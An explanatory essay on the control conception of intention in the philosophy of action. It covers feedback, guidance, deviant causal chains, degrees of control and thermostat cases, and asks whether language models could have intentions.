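# The control conception of intention and its application to artificial systems

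## What the control conception says an intention is

The control conception of intention is a view in the philosophy of action. It holds that an intention is an internal state that tracks what a system is doing and controls it, in a way that responds to the surroundings. For example, a person carrying a full cup of coffee across a room intends to put it on the far table. Her intention started her walking, and it continues to guide how she walks. She slows when the coffee nears the rim, steps round a chair that someone has pushed out, and stops once the cup is down. Philosophers who hold the view define intention by this continuing influence on behaviour. The definition doesn't refer to people or brains, so whether a machine could have an intention, and whether the neural networks behind today's chatbots already do, depends partly on how those systems work inside.

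### Belief, desire and prediction

The woman with the cup also believes that it is full. If she looks down and finds it half empty, her belief was wrong and she ought to drop it. The cup is not on the table yet, but that does not make her intention to put it there mistaken; it is the cup's position that has to change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief should fit the world, while the point of an intention is to make the world fit it. The philosopher Iwan Williams, interviewed for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, gives the example of beer in a fridge. Believing that there is beer in the fridge and intending to put beer there concern almost the same state of affairs, but if the fridge is empty, only the belief is mistaken. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes more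 generally between descriptive internal states, which carry information about the world, and directive ones, which shape what a system does, though a single state can do both.

Direction of fit does not separate an intention from a desire, because a desire is directive too. The woman may want to deliver the coffee hot and also want to stop and talk to a friend by the window. There is nothing wrong with having both desires at once. Intending both would be odd, since an intention settles which of the two she is going to do. Williams's own example is a person who intends to meet a friend for lunch and also intends to leave town for the day. Something has gone wrong with that person's reasoning, and nothing comparable has gone wrong with someone who merely wants to do both. (The planning conception of intention, due mainly to Michael Bratman, starts from this settling role and treats intentions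 as commitments that organise further planning.)

She may also predict that she will spill a little. The prediction might lead her to pick up a cloth, but it does not lead her to tilt the cup, and when the coffee sways she tries to keep it in the cup. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states in its account of intention that an agent need not intend all the side effects it expects.

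Intentions differ in how far ahead they reach. Suppose a woman decides at noon to bring a colleague coffee at three. Her intention at noon is distal, meaning that it is for later, while her intention at three to cross the room now is proximal. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes a model that arranges intentions in a cascade. Distal intentions are at the top. They are fairly abstract and influence which proximal intentions a person forms. Proximal intentions concern the immediate situation, such as this room and this cup, and they set the parameters for motor intentions, which guide the choice of a motor program. Motor intentions specify bodily movements, and for reaching a cup the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists extending the elbow, moving the arm, adjusting the grip and grasping.

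The control conception most easily fits proximal intentions, which are intentions to act now. If a woman intends at noon to go for a walk at three, there is no walking at noon for her intention to control. A defender has to say either that this distal intention already controls something else, such as what other plans she agrees to for three, or that it is disposed to take control when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives a purer example, a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

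Doing something intentionally is different from intending to do it. The encyclopedia adapts a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's reading, he poisons the household intentionally, although he never intended to poison anyone. Someone can also do what he intended without doing it intentionally, for example if he intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgot about it. Philosophers disagree about cases like the pump. Adams and Mele (1989) note in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* that some hold that whoever does a thing intentionally must intend to do it, a position Adams himself had defended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which gives a mathematical definition of intention for artificial agents, proves a weaker requirement.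 Under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world, so effects it could not have foreseen do not count. The control conception does not have to settle these disputes, because it is a theory of the state of intending. The man at the pump certainly has one intention that controls what he does, which is to pump water into the house.

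### The definition in six clauses

"Control conception" describes a family of views, and no single author owns the phrase. The nearest established label is the "control model" of Adams and Mele, who trace their position to a cybernetic theory of purposive behaviour (cybernetics is the study of self-regulating systems) and whose long-range ambition was one model for all goal-directed behaviour. Harry Frankfurt's 1978 account of guidance is another ancestor. The idea also turns up in writing on AI: *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines an intentional state as the one that guides and controls an agent's actions. Combining these views gives a definition with six clauses. An intention is

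1. an internal state of a system,
2. which has an outcome or an action as its target,
3. which starts behaviour and sustains it,
4. which keeps account of progress towards the target,
5. which corrects the behaviour when circumstances change, and
6. which ends when the system succeeds or gives up.

Authors differ over which of these are essential, starting with the internal state. Requiring an internal state excludes any account on which intending is just behaving in a certain pattern. It also excludes the view of some of Anscombe's followers, who deny that an intention is a mental state at all. For them, a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to visiting it, however little she has done so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficult case for this view, in which a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route has taken a wrong turn.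 He can no longer take that route, and it is hard to explain how his walking still aims at it without mentioning an intention that he has.

A more surprising dissent comes from within the control tradition. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's view as an alternative to causal theories of action. On this reading, a movement is an action if the agent is in control of it, whatever its causes. Someone who accepts this could keep the requirement of control and drop the requirement of an internal state. That would be a significant drawback when judging machines, because without an internal state to look for, we would have to decide whether the machine as a whole counts as being in control, and it is not obvious what evidence would settle that.

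The target clause excludes influences on behaviour that have no target. Caffeine may make the woman walk faster, but a caffeine high is not an intention. Ward's harder cases are a heartbeat, which reliably distributes oxygen round the body, and the firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord, which makes a muscle more likely to contract. Neither represents a command to produce its effect, and Ward calls such things triggers. On her account, a directive state is more than a trigger when it can contribute to the same outcome through different behaviours. The woman's intention, for example, can get the cup to the table whichever side of the chair she walks round. Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a target can be. If an intention guides the very thing it represents, its object should be something that can be under way and move towards completion, which suggests that the object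 is an action. Other philosophers accept that a person can intend that something be the case, and the phrase "an outcome or an action" is neutral between the two views.

Requiring the state to start and sustain behaviour excludes idle wishes and judgements about what would be best that never lead to action. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, calls this the executive function and reports that many philosophers of action define intentions by it, as states that represent an action and tend to cause it. They need only tend to cause it, because an intention frustrated by a locked door is still an intention. Lumer contrasts this with a "volitive" function, which he thinks was much more prominent in the philosophical tradition, in which an intention brings together what a person wants and prefers. A state could serve the volitive function without the executive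 one, as when a person concludes, after weighing all her preferences, that she should put the cup down but goes on holding it. The control conception defines intention by the executive function, so on this view she does not (or does not yet) intend to put it down.

The requirement to keep account of progress excludes states that start a movement and then play no further part in it. The definition is worded most loosely here, because it does not specify what keeps this account. In the *Primer*'s list of the roles of intention, agents "track" whether their attempts succeed. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* places the processes for guiding and monitoring inside the intention. Adams and Mele assign incoming information about bodily movement to perception and deny that the intention contains it. The most workable reading is probably that the intention supplies the standard and another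 part of the system reports the current state. A stricter reading, which requires a single state to hold both the standard and the report, would exclude the human intentions that Adams and Mele describe.

The correction clause excludes fixed routines. A wind-up toy that crosses the room in a straight line will hit a chair in its path, and nothing in the toy affects what happens next. Older attempts to define goal-directed behaviour relied heavily on this kind of contrast. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer, in their *Introduction* to a volume on intentions and their limits, list the usual criteria as persistence in reaching an end state, feedback between starting conditions and the activity needed to reach that state, and plasticity, meaning flexible behaviour in response to disturbances. Theorists applied these tests of outward behaviour to organisms and to machines such as missiles. The control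 conception also requires an internal state that produces the flexibility, typically through feedback control, in which a system compares how things are with how they should be and acts on the difference.

Unlike a drive or habit that continues regardless, an intention ends when it succeeds or is abandoned. If the woman kept walking after the cup was on the table, some other state would have to explain it. In the feedback theory of goal pursuit by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, which Seebaß and colleagues describe, nothing more happens once the present condition matches the goal. But many intentions aim to keep something as it is. Her intention to hold the cup level, for example, has no moment of success after which it can lapse. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of agency for AI systems, allows for this by formally defining an intention as a bundle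 of five items, *i* = (*g*, *p*, *κ*, *τ*, *B*): a target or a condition to maintain, a priority, a persistence condition for when the intention should stay in force, a termination condition, and a set of permissible kinds of behaviour. Because persistence and termination are separate, the intention to hold the cup level can stay in force while she carries it and end when she puts it down.

Williams lists five marks of intention: directive function, reach into the future, abstraction, commitment and a role in planning. Only directive function appears explicitly in the six clauses of the control conception, which therefore requires less in some respects. For example, a state could satisfy it without ever entering into a plan. Williams does not offer his marks as an agreed definition. He suspects that a system may have states that are like intentions in some respects and unlike them in others,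 and that listing which marks are present would then be more informative than a yes or no. The six clauses can be used in the same way. If a state in a machine has a target and sustains behaviour but never corrects it, it is worth describing in those terms, whether or not it is called an intention.

### Defining a state by what it does

A functional definition identifies a thing by what it does, whatever it is made of. A heart and a steel machine can both be pumps because both move fluid. The six clauses define intention in this way, by what brings the state about, what it does to behaviour and when it stops. Sam Bennett, who interviews Williams on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, contrasts two descriptions of intending to drink coffee. One describes how it feels, such as an urge towards the mug. The other, which is the only one a functional definition uses, describes its causal role, which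 is to make reaching for the mug more likely and suppress competing actions.

Seebaß and colleagues doubt that this is the whole truth about human intention. They accept goal-directedness as a technical label for certain behaviour in animals or even machines, but consider it wholly inadequate to the central human cases. They also regard functionalism as a survival of the behaviourist idea that mental states are nothing but dispositions to behave. Part of this criticism does not apply to the control conception, which makes a claim about a state inside the system and would be false of a system that behaved in the right way without one, but the rest stands. If human intentions involve more than control, a machine that satisfied all six clauses would share one important part of what people have when they intend something, and showing that it shared the rest would require a separate argument.

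### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. When an input arrives, every unit multiplies the numbers reaching it by the weights of their connections, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

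Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm measures how badly the network does on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Engineers do not write the network's solutions by hand, so nobody can tell from the design alone whether a trained network contains anything like an intention.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) uses the example "To be or not to". Given this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and might rate "be" the highest. The system adds a token to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the answer is complete. Most current models are transformers, which can use information from earlier tokens when processing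 each token. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot intend anything. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and later rounds of training have other objectives. Finding out what a trained model does requires looking at its activations, but finding information there is not enough, because the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and observing what happens to the output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

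Activations are the natural place to look for an intention in a language model, since the weights are the same whatever the model is writing. But each new token requires a new round of computation, and only the text so far and the activations already computed for it carry over from one round to the next. The woman with the cup has to maintain one aim for perhaps ten seconds, while a model writing a paragraph would have to maintain its aim through a hundred or more rounds.

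## How an intention starts, sustains and corrects an action

In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that a movement is an intentional action because of its cause. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do so. On Davidson's causal theory, the movement of her hand is intentional because this desire and this belief cause it. Later causal theorists often replaced the pair with a single intention. In either version, the movement would still be an action even if the mental state vanished as soon as her hand began to move.

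### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This unnerves him so much that his hand goes slack and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the mental state causes the matching result by accident. The accident can also happen outside the body. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

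Davidson says that the climber never chose to loosen his hold, so the climber seems to have a desire but no intention. Other writers retell the story with a climber who does intend to drop his partner and whose intention unnerves him. On the control conception, Davidson's climber has no intention to let go, because he has no state that is controlling his hand or is set to control it. The climber in the retelling has such a state, although it controls nothing on this occasion. It still counts as an intention, like the one frustrated by a locked door, because an intention need only tend to control behaviour.

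One repair to the causal theory puts more detail into the intention. Mele and Moser (1994) require the agent to follow a plan that the intention contains, and the rifleman did not follow his, because it did not include the pigs. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* responds with further counterexamples. Suppose he planned to kill the victim by hitting her in the chest. The bullet hits her there, but a bulletproof vest stops it and the impact throws her onto a knife, which kills her. If the plan requires the bullet itself to kill her, someone will think of another accident, and the plan soon becomes more detailed than any real person's. In every version the rifleman lacks control over how his victim dies, and adding detail to his intention does not give him that control.

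### Guidance during the action

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that causal theories are wrong to distinguish actions from other movements by their prior causes. *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar, 2020) reconstructs his reasons. Those causes may be over by the time the action starts, but a person can guide a movement only while it is happening. The theories also make it hard to explain how people know that they are acting. A woman carrying a cup would have to infer that she is acting from what caused her to set off, but she seems to know it from what is happening now. Frankfurt concluded that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it occurs.

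Frankfurt explained guidance in terms of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when something is ready to compensate for forces that would push it off course, and when the compensation has a different explanation from the disturbance. If a gust blows a drifting boat to the left and the next gust blows it back, the wind explains both movements and nothing has guided the boat. If a sailor turns the rudder against the gust, the sailor is guiding the boat. The compensation need not take place. A driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, may never touch the wheel or the brake. He is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so.

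A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and some mechanism in the body guides that process too, but it isn't something the person does. So Frankfurt set two tasks, explaining what guided behaviour is and explaining when the guidance belongs to the agent. He made more progress with the first. Aguilar finds him notably vague about how guidance comes about in a physical creature, and reports causal theorists' reply that guidance is a mystery without some mechanism that links the agent to the movement. Several causal theorists accepted Frankfurt's point about timing and looked for a cause that lasts as long as the action.

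### The feedback model

Myles Brand, John Bishop, and Adams and Mele all give intention this role. Brand holds that the intention that directly causes an action lasts as long as the guiding and monitoring do. Bishop sets three conditions on control. The behaviour must be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. The intention must keep causing the behaviour until the behaviour is complete. Feedback about how the behaviour is going must also modify it. He pictures the intention as part of a servosystem, a device that uses feedback to hold an output at a required value. Adams and Mele add that, strictly speaking, an intention guides and sustains the bodily movements involved in an action.

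In a feedback loop of this kind, a sensor measures the current state and the loop compares it with the goal. The difference is the error. The loop corrects the error by producing an output that tends to reduce it, and then the cycle repeats.

Suppose a robot starts at 0 m and has to reach a mark at 10 m, and each step covers half the remaining distance. Its first two steps take it to 5 m and 7.5 m. Then somebody shoves it back 2 m, to 5.5 m. The remaining distance is now 4.5 m, so the next step is 2.25 m and takes it to 7.75 m. A second robot follows a list of step lengths that its designer worked out beforehand: 5 m, 2.5 m, 1.25 m and so on. It gets the same shove and continues with the next step on the list.

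| | With feedback | With fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| After two steps | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| After the shove | 5.5 m | 5.5 m |
| After three steps | 7.75 m | 6.75 m |
| After four steps | 8.875 m | 7.375 m |
| After five steps | 9.44 m | 7.69 m |
| In the long run | approaches 10 m | approaches 8 m |

The shove adds 2 m to the error of both robots. The robot with feedback halves its error at every step, including the part the shove caused, so the effect of the shove shrinks toward zero. The robot with fixed steps never removes those 2 m.

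The two robots would have moved identically if nobody had shoved them. An observer therefore could not tell from a recording of an undisturbed run which one had feedback, just as a film of Frankfurt's coasting driver would not show whether he was awake. To find out, the observer has to disturb the robot or look inside it.

The robots also show why Bishop needs more than his sensitivity condition. If the designer had wanted the second robot to stop at 6 m, the designer would have written a different list and the robot would have stopped there. Its behaviour therefore depends on its target, although it cannot recover from a shove. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, treats dependence on a target and the ability to cope with changed conditions as two separate ways in which success can be more than luck. One of Kelley's basketball players can make a free throw when she is tired or cold,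 indoors or outdoors. Another can choose to make it cleanly, off the backboard or off the front of the rim, but only in very precise conditions. Kelley counts both as having control. The control conception requires the first player's kind, because it requires an agent to correct its action when conditions change.

Feedback can correct an action only as accurately as the sensor measures it. If the robot's sensor reads 1 m too high, the robot will settle at 9 m, because the sensor then reads 10 m and the loop has no error left to correct. The robot's goal is still 10 m, and the fault is in the sensor's reading. This fits Adams and Mele's division of labour between intention and perception. A person makes the same sort of error when they intend to put a cup on a table but misjudge the distance and let go of it just short of the edge.

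On this model, a plausible diagnosis of the climber is that the rope fell without any process adjusting his hand to make it fall. If the rope had snagged in his glove, a man letting go deliberately would have shaken it free, whereas the nervous man's hand would have gone on trembling.

Other cases show that a working feedback loop isn't enough for control. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* describes a case in which Ian fires at Jen and an invisible superhero steers the bullet in flight to exactly where Ian meant it to go. The superhero corrects the bullet's path towards Ian's target, but Ian doesn't control it. Bishop responded to a related problem by requiring that the agent's own central mental processes register the feedback and respond to it. This requirement rules out the superhero case, but Aguilar objects that Bishop never says what these central processes are or how they work. If they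 are a control centre that nobody can analyse further, the theory has brought back the unexplained agent it was meant to replace.

Aguilar raises a more basic objection to the whole approach by asking what receives the feedback. Aguilar argues that a single mental state can't plausibly take in information, process it and send out new instructions. If the servosystem does this, Aguilar asks which part of it does, and then which part of that part. For the robot, at least, this regress stops quickly. The part that handles the feedback subtracts one number from another and halves the result, and neither operation needs a further part to oversee it. A person's loops are far more complicated, but the regress would be a problem only if some stage needed all the abilities of the whole system. Aguilar's doubt that an intention could do everything by itself is more convincing. It is compatible with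 the control conception, provided that "controls" means that the intention sets the goal for a larger mechanism.

### Loops within loops

Bringing a colleague coffee involves many control loops at once. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who draws on research into how the brain controls movement, arranges them in a cascade of distal, proximal and motor intentions. Each level has its own goal and can miss it in its own way.

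At the motor level, Pacherie adopts a theory from movement science that the brain uses two kinds of internal model. An inverse model works backwards from the desired position of the hand to the muscle commands that would get it there. A forward model receives a copy of those commands and predicts their effects. The brain can then compare the desired, predicted and actual positions. The prediction is useful because sensory feedback is slow, and a correction that had to wait for it could come too late. Adams and Mele insist on distinguishing the copy of the commands from feedback, because the copy contains information only about which commands were sent, not about what the hand then did.

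When a level cannot correct an error, the error passes to the level above. If the cup is heavier than it looked, the woman tightens her grip and keeps her plan for crossing the room. If a chair is in the way, adjusting her grip will not help, so she has to choose another route. If the colleague has gone home, no route will help, and she has to change the distal intention itself. Pacherie thinks the larger errors also tend to become conscious as they rise.

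Since the lower levels deal with most disturbances, the higher intention may do very little correcting. Pacherie argues, as Frankfurt did about the driver, that an intention controls an action if it would have corrected the action had the lower levels failed. She also agrees with those who count monitoring and correction as part of the intention. Where one draws this boundary makes little difference in a person, but it could matter in a machine, where the component that stores a goal may be quite separate from the one that measures progress. An investigator would then have to decide whether to look for one state or several.

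### Intention as a bias on attention

The philosopher Wayne Wu gives a different account of what an intention does. At any moment an agent perceives many things it could act on and could respond to each in many ways. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem. To act, the agent has to connect one of these things to one response. The woman with the cup can see the table, the window, a friend and a plate of biscuits, and she could walk towards any of them, wave or sit down. On Wu's account, her intention solves the problem by setting weights that bias attention. This makes the table stand out and connects what she sees of it to her walking.

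Psychological evidence supports the idea that intentions have this effect. Carruthers, in *The Will*, reports that active intentions direct attention and searches of memory, so that a student who intends to study starts to wonder where the textbook is. Attention boosts the brain's response to what it selects and suppresses the response to competitors, and an activated motor plan likewise suppresses rival plans. This helps explain how an intention sustains both itself and the action. Once the student has begun to study, they are less likely to notice the video game. Carruthers adds that people welcome signs of progress towards a goal and dislike obstacles to it, which makes them less inclined to consider alternatives that would interfere with it.

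Selection and feedback are compatible, because a feedback loop needs relevant information and biasing attention is one way to supply it. But Wu regards selection as necessary for action. Wu holds that a creature whose stimulus could not have led to a different response at that time is driven by something like a reflex and does not act. The robot on its way to 10 m measures one quantity, and each value of that quantity leads to exactly one step, so by Wu's standard it never acts, even when it recovers from a shove.

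Wu's condition for control says that the intention must direct an "appropriate" connection between attention and response. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) asks what makes a connection appropriate, since attention can misfire just as intentions can. An intention to look at the table might so fluster the woman that her eyes happen to land on it. If "appropriate" excludes such cases, the condition assumes the distinction that a theory of deviance was supposed to explain. Shepherd also doubts that one arrangement of attention and intention, drawn from human psychology, could set the standard for every kind of agent. That seems right, and anyone applying the control conception to machines has reason to treat Wu's proposal as an account of how people control what they do rather than as part of the definition.

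### Degrees of control

Shepherd begins his own account by asking, as people do after a lucky shot, whether the person could do it again. Frankie, a hopeless batter, has just seen a film about believing in oneself. He shuts his eyes, swings hard with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he had almost no control over it, because he would have missed on nearly any other attempt.

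For Shepherd, control is a matter of how reliably behaviour matches a plan. He takes from Brand a formal description of a plan as an ordered triple ⟨*A*, *h*, *g*⟩. *A* is a set of types of behaviour, *h* orders them by how they depend on one another, and *g* specifies which results are the goals. The goals are listed separately because two people can follow the same recipe in the same order, one to make a cake and the other to test the recipe. An agent has control to degree *D*, for a given closeness of match and a given set of circumstances, if its behaviour matches the plan that closely in a proportion *D* of those circumstances, with the plan playing a causal role in every one. Shepherd's example is a darts player who aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. If he hits it 11 times, comes within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, his control is 0.11, 0.46 and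 0.82 for those three standards. Shepherd sees no need to combine these into a single figure.

The figures also depend on which circumstances one includes. Suppose a run by either robot is successful if it ends within 10 cm of the mark after ten steps. If nobody interferes, both robots always succeed, and their degree of control is 1. The results differ if somebody shoves the robot after its second step, by a distance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 m. The robot with feedback still succeeds every time, because even a 3 m shove leaves it only about 2 cm short. The robot with fixed steps succeeds only when the shove is smaller than about 9 cm, which happens in 3% of runs. Shepherd requires the set of circumstances to be large and "well selected", meaning that it must give an informative picture of the agent, and he allows that different sets suit different purposes. For the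 control conception, the informative sets are those with disturbances after the action has begun, because without them a high success rate shows only that the action started well.

Shepherd uses the same apparatus to answer the problem of deviance. He considers the agent's actual situation, including how nervous or tired the agent is, and how it might vary. The agent's behaviour is non-deviantly caused if the plan is among its causes, the result is about as close to the plan as this agent normally gets in such situations, and the result came about by a route that leads to such results often enough. The rifleman's success was deviant because causing pigs to stampede is not a reliable way to kill someone.

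The climber is a harder case because dropping someone is easy. In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021), Sarah Paul argues that if almost any tremor would release the rope, then trembling reliably leads from the plan to its success, so the climber's letting go counts as non-deviant. The same goes for a man whose nerves make him spill his martini. Shepherd accepts this for genuine cases of easy success, where the plan specifies no particular way of letting go and any movement would do, but he denies that the traditional examples are like that. He says readers picture a controlled way of spilling the drink and compare the jittery spill with it. Kelley similarly grants the climber a slight degree of control, but too little for intentional action.

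Neither answer is fully convincing, since the climber seems to have no control of the relevant kind, even if his hand would have opened nine times out of ten. The case of the snagged rope suggests a better answer. If the set of circumstances includes obstacles to letting go, the trembling climber fails in most of them and the deliberate climber succeeds. Kim Frost would object that anyone who chooses the circumstances to get this result is relying on a prior idea of which cases are deviant. But an obstacle is anything that would push the outcome away from the target, and one can list obstacles without deciding who is acting intentionally. Shepherd's reply to Frost was more modest. He said that if solving the problem means finding a special feature that makes causation non-deviant, there is no solution, and the right course is to understand how to move past the problem.

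### Is the definition circular?

People often explain control over one's actions as reliably doing what one intends. On that explanation, the control conception becomes the claim that an intention is a state that reliably makes behaviour match one's intentions. This may be true, but it would be useless for finding out whether a machine has intentions, because we would have to identify its intentions before we could check whether they controlled anything.

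Shepherd's earlier paper, *The Contours of Control*, contains a similar but different circle. He first defines exercising control as behaviour that matches an intention and has non-deviant causes, then points out that "non-deviant" seems to mean "controlled". He avoids this circle by starting from success rates, which he can state without mentioning deviance. But in that paper the rates mostly measure success in carrying out intentions, so a control-based definition of intention that used them would still be circular.

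*The Shape of Agency* removes most of the difficulty by measuring control against what Shepherd calls plan-states. A plan-state represents something as to be done, helps to cause it and belongs to the agent as a whole, unlike, for example, a state of the early visual system. Intentions are plan-states, and desires, urges and some emotions may be too. Shepherd can therefore explain control without saying what an intention is. But he relies on the notion of representing something as to be done, which is what makes a state directive. A defender of the control conception would have to explain that notion independently. Ward's test, on which a directive state can produce the same outcome through different behaviours, might do this without mentioning intention.

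Kelley's definition is more general. Someone controls a movement if she aims at it, if it would still have matched her aim had things been slightly different, and if her aim helps to explain why. The explanation must also run mainly through her own mind and body, or through something outside them that she is using as a means. An aim is any representation of the movement in a positive or to-be-realised way, and an intention is only one kind of aim. Using this account of control to define intention would not be circular, but the notion of aim is too broad to define intention by itself. Kelley counts foreseen side effects as aims, so a bomber who attacks a munitions factory and expects civilian deaths aims at those deaths in this sense. If an intention were simply an aim that controls behaviour, he would also intend them, and most philosophers want to be able to deny that.

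Frankfurt's account avoids the circle by leaving intentions out. He takes guidance to be a readiness to compensate, which a spider has when it moves its legs to cross a floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore places the spider's activity on a level below intentional action. Some of Frankfurt's successors go further and try to explain action in general without treating psychological states as causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the versions of this approach proposed so far. The control conception requires an internal state, but it can still adopt the idea of compensation and add that such a state sets the target.

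The result is close to how engineers use the word "control". Shepherd notes that engineers and biologists credit a system with control when they can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system towards them. The rule for the robot, *x* + (10 − *x*)/2, contains a target, a measured position and a correction, and we can understand it and test whether a machine follows it without the concept of intention. If control means this, the control conception can define an intention as an internal state that supplies the target for such a process, and the circularity objection fails. But control then becomes very common. The number 10 in the robot's program supplies a target, and so does the setting on a thermostat, so some other part of the definition has to distinguish intentions from these.

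## What separates an intention from a thermostat setting

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C in a cold room. The thermostat turns the heating on, keeps it on until the room is warm, and then turns it off. If a window is open, the heating runs for longer. The setting is an internal state with a target. It starts and sustains the heating and, with the help of a thermometer, tracks progress and corrects for disturbances. The setting therefore meets five of the six clauses of the control conception. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat intends to warm the room, so the definition looks far too easy to satisfy.

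The sixth clause, about ending, gives some reason to deny that a thermostat setting is an intention. The setting stays at 20°C until a person changes it, even if the house has no roof and can't reach that temperature. But an engineer could add a cut-out that cancels the setting after an hour without any rise in temperature, and it would be odd if that turned the setting into an intention.

The fact that a householder sets a thermostat's target does not distinguish it from an intention, because people can also get their intentions from someone else. If a woman carries a cup across a room because her manager told her to, the intention is still hers. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reviews cybernetic theories on which a device's goal depends on how the device works now, not on what its designer had in mind. On these theories, a weapon that homes in on innocent people has that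 goal even if its designer intended something else.

### Accepting a very thin intention

One reply is to accept the result, as McCarthy (1979) did for beliefs and goals in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He ascribed to a simple thermostat only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather and does not understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He admitted that this has little benefit for a thermostat, which we already understand without it. But thermostats measure and store temperatures in many different ways, and the same beliefs and goal can describe them all.

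McCarthy also suggested calling an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If the setting counts as an intention, a thermostat's output is deliberate by this definition. In a room at 18°C, a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on, but it would have left the heating off if set to 15°C.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to resist the philosopher Daniel Dennett's willingness to explain a thermostat's behaviour by what it wants and perceives. Suppose an animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover just those behaviours, so "it wants food" unifies facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. But in any one thermostat, a single mechanism already explains every flick of the switch, so saying that it wants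 something unifies nothing further.

McCarthy's position is consistent, but if every stored target is an intention, then by finding an intention in a language model we would learn only that the model stores a target. A defender of the control conception therefore has reason to look for a stricter reading first.

### Two senses of "tracking"

When McCarthy's heating system once made it too hot upstairs, he wondered whether a thermostat "mistakenly believed" that the rooms or the water were too cold. No thermostat had made either mistake. A controller had sent the signal to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck.

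On the control conception, an intention tracks what a system is doing. "Tracks" can mean only that a state corresponds to what the system is doing, so that anyone who could read the state would know what that was. It can also mean that the state plays a part in monitoring, in which the system compares results with a target and registers the difference. The controller's "shut the valve" state corresponded to what the controller was doing, which was sending that signal. But nothing compared the valve's position with the signal, so the controller had no record that it had failed. The thermostat upstairs kept measuring the temperature, so the system as a whole monitored the result it was supposed to produce, but not the action it was using to produce it.

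The definition needs to include monitoring because a state can correspond perfectly to what a system does without controlling it, as with a lamp that lights up whenever a boiler is running.

McCarthy's household worked around the valve by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system could physically have done the same, but no part of it detected the failure and switched to another method.

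### Requiring the state to represent the goal

Another reply to the objection is that an intention must represent its goal. The number on a thermostat's dial represents a temperature to the people who read it, but perhaps nothing to the thermostat. Tugby mentions the idea that goal-directed systems contain representations of their goals, and objects that simple systems could hardly have them. This is a problem for a theory that has to cover kidneys and missiles, but the control conception would benefit from excluding simple systems, if somebody could say what representing a goal involves.

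The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 2007 that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what job it does as a representation. He called this the job description challenge. What gives a representation its particular content, such as what makes a map a map of Paris, is a separate question. Ramsey was especially worried about answers that count too many things as representations. The immune system, for example, reliably reacts to infections but does not represent them, so reacting reliably to something is not enough to represent it.

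Nearly all of Ramsey's examples are descriptive, like maps and memories. Zina Ward poses the same challenge for directive states. Some everyday objects, such as a blueprint or the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner, represent what to do, and she asks what an internal state must do to deserve the same description. The usual answers do not carry over to directive states. One popular answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking in the environment, but a goal that nobody has reached is not yet in the environment to track.

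Ward starts from what representations explain. If an animal's perceptual state represents an object's size, this helps explain how the animal recognises that size from near and far, even though the light reaching its eyes differs. Similarly, a directive representation should explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. The intention explains why they would get the ingredient in any of these circumstances.

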